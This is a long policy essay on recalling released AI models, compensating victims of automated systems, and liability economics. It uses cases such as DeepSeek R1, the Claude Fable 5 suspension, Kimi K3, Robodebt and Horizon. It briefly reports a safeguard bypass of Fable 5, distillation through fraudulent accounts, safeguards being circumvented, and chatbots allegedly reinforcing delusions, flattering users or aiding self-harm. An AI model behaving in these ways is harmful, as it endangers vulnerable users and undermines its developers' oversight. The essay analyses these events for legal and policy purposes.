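By the time Italy acted against DeepSeek, most people downloading R1 were getting a version modified by someone else. About a week after the release, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, counted more than 500 modified versions on the site, with 2.5 million downloads in total, five times as many as the original. An order to remove DeepSeek's own files would not have stopped most of this downloading.

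### How copies spread

People alter published models for ordinary reasons. They round the weights so that a model fits on a laptop, fine-tune it on legal documents, or merge it with another model. Some alter a model so that it stops refusing requests. People also train smaller models on a published model's answers, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek trained models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers and published the six resulting models alongside R1. A distilled model need not contain any of the original's weights, so a site that searches for copies of the original file won't find it.

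Alibaba reported in September 2025 that developers had made more than 170,000 models from its Qwen family, which had been downloaded over 600 million times. Download counts overstate the number of users, because a company's servers may download the same model every day and each download is counted. They also exclude copies that people share privately.

Meta's first LLaMA model shows how quickly a restricted release can become a public one. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent copyright notices to sites including GitHub, but by the middle of March hobbyists had the smallest version running on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford had also fine-tuned that version into a chatbot, Alpaca, for under $600, using 52,000 examples written by an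 OpenAI model. They soon took down Alpaca's public demo because of cost and safety concerns, but other people already knew how to reproduce the model.

A developer that withdraws its own model can do little about copies already made. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published the model WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later, saying it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Users had already uploaded copies to Hugging Face. Microsoft had released the model under a licence that permanently allowed anyone to copy and share it, so these copies were lawful, and commercial services continued to sell access to the model.

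A published model may stay available even when there is a very serious reason to withdraw it. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and urged sites to stop distributing versions without safeguards. The company Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but users put a mirror of it on the same site.

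### Turning off a hosted model

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the reason to be that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June and access returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

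No court could recall R1 in this way. The recall was also blunt, since American customers lost both models for nearly three weeks because of an order about foreigners. But they got the models back, and if the government's fears had been right, users could not have exploited the flaw while Anthropic worked on it.

Recalling a hosted model does not remove the same ability from other models. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique and found that it exposed a few minor, known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any such technique.

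### Whom an order can reach

| Who receives the order | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Ends official downloads, updates and support | Every existing copy |
| Hosting sites | Takes the model off the sites where most people look | Private copies, file-sharing networks, sites in other countries |
| Cloud providers | Stops them selling access to the model | Customers who run it privately on rented machines |
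| Businesses using the model | Takes it out of their products | Firms that nobody has identified |
| Users abroad | Very little unless their own courts help | Nearly everything |

A court order against the developer can still affect what the developer has not published. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Unbundling AI Openness* that a model consists of several components, and a developer may release the weights while keeping the training data to itself. A court could stop that developer from using the data to train a successor.

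Hosting sites usually remove a model's weights on request, without a court order, particularly when they receive a copyright notice. But it is unclear whether anyone owns a copyright in the weights, because American copyright requires human authorship and a training process sets the weights. A site can find exact copies automatically by comparing files' digital fingerprints. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so altered copies are harder to find.

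Cloud providers matter most for very large models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (essentially its weights). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of the eight Nvidia H200 chips in a common type of server. Almost everyone who uses K3 therefore depends on a data centre, and an order can reach its operator.

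Businesses that rely on a model will resist its removal. In July 2026 a trade group for small technology companies published a letter from 179 American start-ups against a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, reports that the group found nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on such models. A judge would have to weigh the losses of such businesses, as with ChatGPT's users.

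Licence terms do little to make recall possible. Meta's licences let it withdraw permission from anyone who breaks its rules, and require that person to delete the model. But Meta has to find the user first, and then sue somewhere that will enforce the judgment. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for intelligence work, although Meta's terms forbid military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do little else. Someone who didn't get the weights from Meta may never have accepted the terms.

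*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that developers of open models should meet the same legal standards as everyone else, with a narrow exemption for nonprofit research. Exempt institutions would have to limit their models to non-commercial use and give access only to verified researchers. Those conditions are fair, but they would not make a model recallable. Meta placed similar restrictions on LLaMA, and it leaked in about a week.

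### Gun files and DVD codes

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, published files for a mostly plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down, because putting them online might count as exporting weapons without a licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days and copied them to file-sharing sites.

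The group later sued and asked for a preliminary injunction so that it could publish these and other files during the case. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that refusing would only delay publication if the group eventually won. If the court granted the injunction and the group then lost, the files already published would stay online for ever, so a temporary order would in effect be permanent. The same reasoning favours delaying the publication of a model's weights by three months over releasing them immediately.

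The ruling kept the unpublished files off the group's website until 2018, when the government settled and agreed to let it post them. The files went up on 27 July. Four days later, in a suit brought by several states, a federal judge in Seattle suspended the government's permission. People had already downloaded the files thousands of times, and the group's founder, Cody Wilson, began selling them by mail to customers in the United States. Since 2021, federal rules have again restricted posting such files online. By then volunteers had published better designs, including the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that fighters in Myanmar have used against the military government.

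The 2016 ruling held back files that Wilson had not yet released. Nobody recalled the pistol files published in 2013, and the restrictions did not stop other people from designing successors. For AI, this suggests that a court can do a lot about a particular unpublished model but much less about the methods for building one like it.

The film industry had the same trouble with a program called DeCSS. The industry scrambled DVDs with a system that manufacturers licensed as a trade secret. DeCSS, which a Norwegian teenager had helped to write, unscrambled them, and it appeared online in October 1999. The association that licensed the system sued Andrew Bunner and others who had posted the program, and in January 2000 a California judge ordered them to remove it. Opponents printed the code on T-shirts, and the association's lawyers put it into a public court file before asking the judge to seal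 it.

California's Supreme Court held in 2003 that free speech did not rule out such an order. An appeals court cancelled the order the next year because so many people had published the code by January 2000 that it was probably no longer a secret. Under trade secret law, the more widely people spread a leak, the weaker the case becomes against anyone who posts it afterwards. A developer whose weights leak would face the same problem if it relied on trade secret law.

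A different law still applied after the code had spread. In 2000 Lewis Kaplan, a federal judge in New York, used the ban on tools for getting around copy protection to stop the hacker magazine *2600* from posting DeCSS. He knew the code was available elsewhere, but answered that a person may not burn a neighbour's pasture just because a wildfire is already heading for it. The ban doesn't depend on secrecy, so it also worked against 321 Studios, a company that sold DVD-copying software. The company lost in court in 2004 and closed that year. Free programs can still copy DVDs, but large companies do not sell such software in shops.

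### StarLink maize

The most successful of these recalls involved a physical product, a genetically modified maize called StarLink. American regulators approved it in 1998 only for animal feed and industrial use, because they could not rule out that one of its proteins caused allergies in people. In 2000 farmers grew it on about 340,000 acres, less than half a percent of the country's maize. That September, campaigners found it in taco shells.

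Food companies recalled about 300 products. Aventis, the company behind StarLink maize, gave up the crop's approval within weeks and paid to divert the harvest to animal feed, and the government bought contaminated seed from other firms. Grain elevators had mixed StarLink with ordinary maize, so farmers who had never planted it lost sales too. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated that the episode lowered maize prices by 6.8% for at least a year. Aventis and other companies settled with farmers for $110 million.

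Inspectors kept testing shipments for years. Japan found StarLink in an American cargo in late 2002, two years after farmers had stopped planting it. By 2008 it had become so rare that the US government no longer recommended routine tests, but researchers reported finding it in food on sale in Saudi Arabia as late as 2013.

An AI recall would lack several things that helped this one. People and animals eat maize, so the unwanted stock shrinks, and a farmer has to buy or save seed to grow more. A model's copies don't wear out, and making another costs almost nothing. Inspectors also had a cheap test for the protein, but no simple test can identify a model that somebody trained on the recalled model's answers. Most maize passes through a limited number of grain elevators and ports. Hugging Face and the cloud companies are the nearest equivalent for AI, but people can bypass them much more easily.

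### What partial removal is worth

Supporters of takedowns reply that a takedown can help even if some copies are never found. Removing a model from the main sites makes it harder to find, cuts it off from corrections and improvements, and keeps it out of products that law-abiding companies sell. Each of these effects should reduce its use, although there is little direct evidence on how much.

Some of the best evidence comes from online piracy. The economists Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied British court orders that made internet providers block piracy sites. Blocking one large site, the Pirate Bay, in 2012 had little effect on total piracy because users moved to other sites. Blocking 53 sites in November 2014 cut visits to those sites by 90%, and total piracy fell by 22% among affected users. So blocking works better when it covers many sites at once, but total piracy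 falls much less than visits to the blocked sites.

Suppose people download a model 3 million times a month, and after one month a court orders the main sites to remove it. Without the order, the model would have 18 million downloads after six months. If the order cut new downloads by 90%, the total would be 4.5 million, or 75% fewer. If it cut them by 22%, the total would be 14.7 million, or 18% fewer. If the 90% cut came after three months instead of one, the total would be 9.9 million, or 45% fewer. The speed of the order therefore matters about as much as its thoroughness, and lawsuits usually take longer than a month.

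There is also some evidence from AI. In 2025 researchers at Oxford counted nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons for image generators that produced pictures of particular real people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, mostly from the site Civitai. That May, Civitai banned add-ons of real people under pressure from payment companies. By July, journalists at 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded saved copies. That is about a seventh of the earlier number, though others had probably moved to places harder to search. The ban also removed an easy way for the add-ons' makers to earn money.

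Old models lose users to newer ones, so a model that nobody can update may fade from use within a year or two. This helps with ordinary commercial use, but it is less reassuring when the danger comes from something the model can already do. A model that produces convincing abuse images today will still produce them in ten years, even if no business wants it.

A takedown mainly deters casual users, so it is most effective against harms that many people commit on impulse, such as making a fake nude of a classmate, and least effective against harms that a few determined people could cause. One drawback is that defenders who obey the law would lose the model while some attackers kept it.

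### Kimi K3 and the open letter

In July 2026 this argument, which had concerned old files, extended to Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the most capable models in the world. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 to build K3, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 contained anything from Fable 5.

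Researchers disagreed about whether the dates allowed Moonshot to distill K3 from Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended it three days later and restored it on 1 July. K3 came out in mid-July, so Moonshot would have had between two and three weeks of public access, with a long gap in the middle. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers pointed to K3's technical innovations and the lack of evidence for distillation. Moonshot's head of business sales, Huang Zhenxin, credited the model's original architecture and denied that it was a distilled copy, according to 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默*.

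There is much better evidence that Moonshot had copied from other Claude models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed another 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. It also accused Moonshot of secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude, nearly 300,000 of them in ten days, and keeping some of the answers for training. But the September report concerns Claude Opus, an older and less capable line than Fable, and does not link the exchanges to K3.

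American officials were meanwhile considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It began with 25 signatories, and EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed but Anthropic refused. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026).

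The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", as Microsoft had found with WizardLM-2. They argue that the benefits outweigh this loss of control. Companies can run an open model on their own machines without depending on one supplier, many outsiders can look for its flaws, and defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

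Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and investors in start-ups want cheap models for them to build on. Anthropic had the opposite interest, since a strong free model takes away its customers. But the point about defenders doesn't depend on who makes it. It is the best argument against removing a model after publication, when attackers already have copies, though it is weaker before publication, when a developer could still give the model to defenders first.

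The letter treats distillation as a normal technique, distinct from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models, which the signatories would leave to "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate when a lab has permission. The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests, but it is unclear what such frameworks could do about a model that is already public.

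### Could any remedy reach K3?

Moonshot published K3's full weights on 27 July, according to Huxiu, five days after Kratsios's accusation. Until then K3 was in effect a hosted model, and withdrawing it would have been as simple as Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5. In practice only Moonshot or the Chinese authorities could have withdrawn it, because an American court has no direct power over a company's servers in Beijing. After 27 July neither Moonshot nor the authorities could have retrieved every copy.

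Anthropic could still sue Moonshot, claiming that Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms of service, obtained access by fraud or stole trade secrets. Copyright would probably help less, because the United States generally doesn't protect text that a model writes without a human author. If Anthropic won damages, it would have to collect them from assets outside China or through Chinese courts, which have only occasionally enforced American judgments.

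Proving the link to K3 would be hard. Anthropic's records can show which answers it sent to Moonshot's accounts, but not which of those answers Moonshot used for training. Moonshot's training records would settle that, and Moonshot has little reason to hand them over.

A claim against the companies that now host K3 would be even weaker. They never agreed to Anthropic's terms for the accounts Moonshot used. Trade secret law can bind a person who knows a secret was stolen, but a host could answer, as Bunner did, that the material was already public when the host posted it. The US International Trade Commission can block unlawful imports, but a federal appeals court held in 2015 that this power covers physical goods, not digital files.

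The government has more options than Anthropic does. It could forbid American cloud companies from offering K3, which would make the model much less convenient to use in the United States because of its size. The ban would not affect users in other countries, or people who train a smaller model on K3's answers and publish it under another name.

If Moonshot took customers from Anthropic, money could in principle make up for the loss, but Anthropic's larger concern is that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. Its own experiments suggest that such a model can help develop dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects. An award to Anthropic would not help people harmed by a resulting attack, and they would have to trace the attack to K3 before they could sue anyone.

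Anthropic's most effective response was to close the accounts, which stopped further copying but could not retrieve the answers Moonshot already had. A lab that now trains its own model on K3 would have no dealings with Anthropic, so Anthropic would have no contract to enforce.

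## How well has compensation worked when the injury could not be undone?

Closing Moonshot's accounts protected Anthropic from further copying, but steps like that can't help people an AI system has already hurt. If the injury is a death, a prison term or a mental breakdown, a court can offer little except money.

### What the money is for

The law treats a death mainly as a loss to the people left behind. In England, dependants can claim the income that the dead person would have spent on them. A spouse or the parents of a child can also claim a fixed sum for bereavement, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020. The parents of a 16-year-old usually have no lost income to claim, so whoever caused the death may owe them little more than that sum and the cost of the funeral. When the government decides which roads to make safer, it values preventing one death at more than £2 million, but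 the bereavement award is only meant to acknowledge grief. American juries can award much more, especially in states that allow damages for lost companionship or to punish the defendant.

Some governments compensate people for lost liberty on a set scale. The United States pays people wrongly convicted in federal court up to $50,000 for each year in prison. Few people would agree to go to prison for that amount, but a set scale spares the claimant an argument about what each year was worth.

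Psychological injury is harder to claim for. English courts generally compensate a psychiatric illness that someone's carelessness caused, but not distress that falls short of an illness, however severe.

People whose secrets are leaked or whose records are false may get no compensation until someone uses the information. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's name-matching software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages in federal court over those reports, because the agency had not sent the others' reports to any other business. Someone whose medical notes are in a model that has not yet repeated them would face the same objection.

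Money can replace a salary or pay for therapy. For losses it cannot replace, an award is closer to an admission that somebody did wrong, so claimants often care about how the other side treats them as well as how much it pays.

### Three scandals with older software

The best evidence on compensation after automated harm comes from three government scandals, none of which involved AI of the kind companies now sell. Australia's Robodebt used a fixed formula, and Britain's Horizon was conventional accounting software. In the Netherlands, officials enforced a rigid rule and used a statistical model to pick which applications to check.

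Robodebt was a system for finding people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. The formula showed her earning A$500 every fortnight, including while she was on benefits, and produced a debt she did not owe. She then had to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from years before.

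Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It conceded a test case in November 2019 and began refunds in 2020. A first class action settlement, approved in 2021, added A$112 million, a few hundred dollars per person. The judge who approved it had seen little evidence that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported that government lawyers had warned about the scheme in 2014.

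Lawyers used the new evidence to reopen the case, and in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800. Up to A$13.5 million will go to legal costs and the rest to administration. The judge thanked Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

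Robodebt compensation could have counted as income and reduced recipients' benefits, so Parliament passed an exemption in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that financed the class action has gone to an appeals court over its own payout.

In the Dutch childcare allowance scandal, the tax office began around 2005 to treat small errors, such as a missing signature, as grounds to reclaim the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the office's risk model had given higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. A parliamentary inquiry called its December 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned a month later.

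The first compensation went to a few hundred families in late 2019. The government then promised every affected parent at least €30,000. It expected about 26,000 parents, but more than 60,000 people applied and officials have accepted over 40,000. Families lost homes and marriages while they waited, and courts placed more than 1,600 of their children in care between 2015 and 2021.

Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made the postmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, cover the supposed losses, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimated that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Families attributed 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. The Inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams,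 had no power to decide liability and no medical evidence on these deaths, but he did not rule out a connection.

In December 2019, 20 years after the Horizon rollout began, 555 postmasters settled their lawsuit for £57.75 million. Lawyers and the company that had financed the case took about £46 million, which left roughly £20,000 for each postmaster. The government and the Post Office later set up several compensation schemes, which had paid about £1,666 million to over 13,300 claimants by the end of July 2026, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). By October, the total had passed £1.7 billion and 87% of claims had been settled, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026).

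| | People harmed | First harm to first redress | Paid or agreed | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | 2015 to 2020 | About A$1.3 billion in refunds and settlements | Up to A$73.5 million for the 2026 settlement |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Over 40,000 parents, and their children | About 2005 to 2019 | At least €1.2 billion in flat payments | Part of a total that officials put above €5 billion in 2022 |
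| Horizon | Over 13,300 paid so far | 1999 to 2019 | Over £1.7 billion | £126.1 million in legal costs to June 2026 |

The Horizon figure comes from *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) and covers only the schemes' own lawyers. The schemes also paid £56.5 million for claimants' lawyers and experts, which brings the total to about 11p for every £1 of compensation. The scheme for people whose convictions the courts had overturned spent 26p per £1 of compensation on its own lawyers.

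### Why it took so long

The people who could have shown that the systems were wrong worked for the organisations responsible for them. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate. Dutch parents who asked for their files in 2019 received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

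AI could make this worse. Tran argues that opaque systems put claimants at a persistent disadvantage in gathering evidence. Fujitsu's engineers could trace a false shortfall to a particular bug, but the developer of a language model often cannot say why the model produced a given answer. Even full disclosure may therefore not show what went wrong.

The burden also fell on individuals at each stage. From 1999, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, which a village postmaster had no access to. The compensation schemes then asked people to show what they had lost up to 20 years earlier. The Post Office's first offers in difficult cases were often "unnecessarily adversarial", Williams wrote in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation*. Some offers rose by more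 than £100,000 after claimants refused them, according to the Inquiry's *Has "Full and Fair Redress" been delivered to Claimants in all schemes?*. People who were too tired or too poor to refuse probably got less than they should have.

Causation was hardest to prove for the worst injuries. A postmaster could show that he had paid £10,000 for a shortfall that never existed, but his family would struggle to show that the debt had caused his death. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands found that child protection measures were no more common among the affected Dutch families than among similar ones. That is evidence about the whole group, but it cannot show whether the tax office's demands broke up a particular family. Evidence on the average effect of chatbots will likewise be unable to show whether a chatbot harmed a particular person.

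The Post Office also had many claims to process. Its main scheme had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021, and another 12,192 arrived later. When a new government took office in July 2024, more than four years after the High Court case, only 2,500 postmasters had final settlements, according to a minister's *Oral statement to Parliament*. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) quotes Williams's finding that a "significant percentage" of the postmasters who died during the Inquiry had not received full redress.

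Flat payments did the most to speed up compensation. By July 2026 more than 9,300 people in the main scheme had taken a fixed sum, usually £75,000, instead of having officials assess their losses. The fixed sum is more than some people lost and less than others did, but it avoids years of argument, and people with larger losses can still ask for an assessment.

A consumer chatbot could produce as many claims without a scandal on this scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If one in every 50,000 of them had a serious claim, there would be 10,000 claims, about as many as the Horizon schemes had when Williams reported.

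### What the lawsuits achieved

The lawsuits were slow, but they accomplished a good deal. The 555 postmasters forced the release of Fujitsu's log of known errors, and the judge compared the Post Office's defence of the system to insisting that the earth is flat. No regulator had uncovered the system's faults in 20 years. The judgments led to the compensation schemes and, after a television drama in January 2024, to a law that cancelled hundreds of convictions at once. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 but did not stop it. One welfare recipient's test case ended its central practice two years later.

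The Dutch courts did much worse. The highest administrative court for these cases upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and a persistent lawyer, two members of parliament and a few journalists did more than any judgment to expose it. Australia's Robodebt case also suggests that a lawsuit can stop a harmful system before anyone fully understands what went wrong, but a settlement may end the search for evidence too soon.

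Most of the money came from taxpayers. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, has accepted a moral duty to contribute, and a committee of MPs has urged it to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. All three groups of victims had compensation backed by a government, but people injured by a small AI company may have nobody comparable to pay them.

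### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Suits against chatbot makers have moved faster. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product, but left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states.

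The families waited about two years, compared with 20 for the postmasters. Character.AI also stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while the suits were pending. But the settlement terms are private, and no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. So the next family to sue has no finding to rely on, and other companies can't tell how much they would likely have to pay over a death.

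A well-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025. His parents say that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that ChatGPT kept talking to him. OpenAI responded that he had been at risk for years and had got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Unlike the postmasters, these families have a full record of what the system told the victim, because the chat logs survive. The logs do not show what the victim would have done without the chatbot. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act rather than the legal result of someone else's carelessness, although there are exceptions. The families' strongest cases will probably be those in which the chatbot gave instructions or discouraged someone from telling a parent, because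 that conduct goes well beyond failing to prevent a death.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

State governments can avoid much of that argument. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They accuse it of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust, then reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Dozens of private suits were already pending.

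The states rely on consumer protection law, under which the main question is whether OpenAI misled people or treated them unfairly. They can win penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. But penalties normally go to the state, not to bereaved families, though Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the suits also seek damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some states also ask the courts to restrict self-improving AI models until OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. That request is at least as vague as Florida's request for "independent guardrails".

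OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, and repeated the call for industry-wide policies it had made in response to Florida. In August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the states' allegations may concern events before that launch. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media has said that some of its protections don't work as intended. The new version may reduce the need for an order, but it does not resolve a claim over an earlier death.

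Idaho's complaint lists "lost loved ones" among the irreparable harms. If the state is right, its suit can at most prevent more such deaths. The nearest precedent suggests that this may take some time. Most states sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children, and the company settled in August 2026 for $18 billion and a promise of stronger safety measures. A case against OpenAI that took as long would end in the summer of 2029.

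### Images that keep circulating

Sometimes thousands of people each cause a small part of one lasting injury. The US Supreme Court dealt with this in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). A woman the courts called Amy was abused as a child by her uncle, who took photographs of the abuse that people were still trading years later. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing images of child abuse, two of which showed her. She sought her full losses from him, nearly $3.4 million, mostly for lost earnings and therapy.

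Under the usual test of causation, Paroline owed Amy nothing, because so many other people had the images that her losses would have happened without him. Everyone else who had them could make the same argument, leaving her with no compensation at all. The trial judge followed this reasoning and awarded her nothing, but the appeals court held Paroline liable for all her losses.

The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that each offender should pay an amount that fits his "relative role" in causing the losses. The amount must be more than a token but less than the whole. Judges should consider how many other offenders have been caught or are likely to be, how many images the defendant had, and whether he passed them on. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that nobody could calculate this amount and thought Congress had to write a better law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have made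 Paroline pay everything, so that he, not Amy, would bear the risk that other offenders were never caught.

Sotomayor's rule is better for the victim when a defendant is rich, but it would make a man with two images owe millions. The majority's rule is fairer to him but leaves Amy collecting for the rest of her life. If 10,000 people had her photographs, each would owe an equal share of $340, and most of them would never come to court. Congress tried to fix this in 2018 by setting a minimum of $3,000 per offender and letting victims choose a single $35,000 payment from a public fund. At $3,000 each, Amy would need more than 1,100 convictions to recover her $3.4 million in losses.

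*Paroline* interprets a criminal statute, so it doesn't bind a judge in a civil suit over AI-made fake nudes, but its reasoning carries over fairly well. A company whose service generates an image is close to its origin, so a judge who compared the defendants' roles could give the company a much larger share than someone who forwarded the image once. The company is also far easier to find than the people who shared the image. If someone made the image on their own computer with a downloaded model, the victim has to look for individuals instead.

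Since May 2026, American platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Quick removal probably helps a victim more than a lawsuit two years later would. But a cropped or altered copy may not count as identical, and then she has to find and report that one too.

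## Does the threat of damages still deter when the harm exceeds what a company can pay?

Even when compensation comes too late to help one family, it may protect others, because the prospect of paying makes companies more careful. But the worst AI accidents people fear would cost more than any developer owns.

### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability and safety regulation is based on four factors. One is whether companies or regulators know more about the danger and the cost of reducing it. A company usually knows its own product better than an official does, so it often makes sense to let the company choose its precautions and pay if they fail. An agency may know more when the research is expensive or draws on accidents at many companies.

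Shavell also considered whether the company could pay for the harm, and whether it might escape a lawsuit because the victims are scattered, the injury appears years later or nobody can prove who caused it. Finally, he compared the running costs of courts and regulators. Courts have work to do only after an accident, while regulators have to inspect even companies that would never have caused one.

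Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability over regulation, but the risk that a company can't pay or won't be sued favours regulation. AI developers hold the test results and training records, which favours liability, although they sometimes misjudge their own models, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. A developer that publishes its weights has a good chance of escaping a suit, since victims would have to trace an attack to a particular model.

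### A worthwhile precaution that the company skips

A person or company that can't pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, since it can lose no more than its assets.

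Suppose an AI developer is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. Spending $1 billion on testing and security would cut the chance to 0.5%. That would lower the expected harm from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, which is more than the spending. But a developer worth $20 billion can't lose more than $20 billion. The same spending would lower the developer's own expected loss by only $100 million, from $200 million to $100 million, so the developer won't spend the $1 billion.

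The result depends on the developer's wealth and on the legal rule:

| What the developer is worth | What the testing saves it under strict liability | What it saves under negligence | Does the developer pay for the testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion | No |
| $80 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | No |
| $150 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion | Only under negligence |
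| $300 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| $500 billion or more | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

Under strict liability, the testing pays for itself only if the developer is worth at least about $200 billion. Under negligence, $100 billion is enough, because a developer that took proper care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Shavell proved that, in general, companies start to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability. This advantage depends on the court knowing what proper care was. If the court would excuse a developer that skipped the testing, the threat of damages gives the developer no reason to test, however much it is worth.

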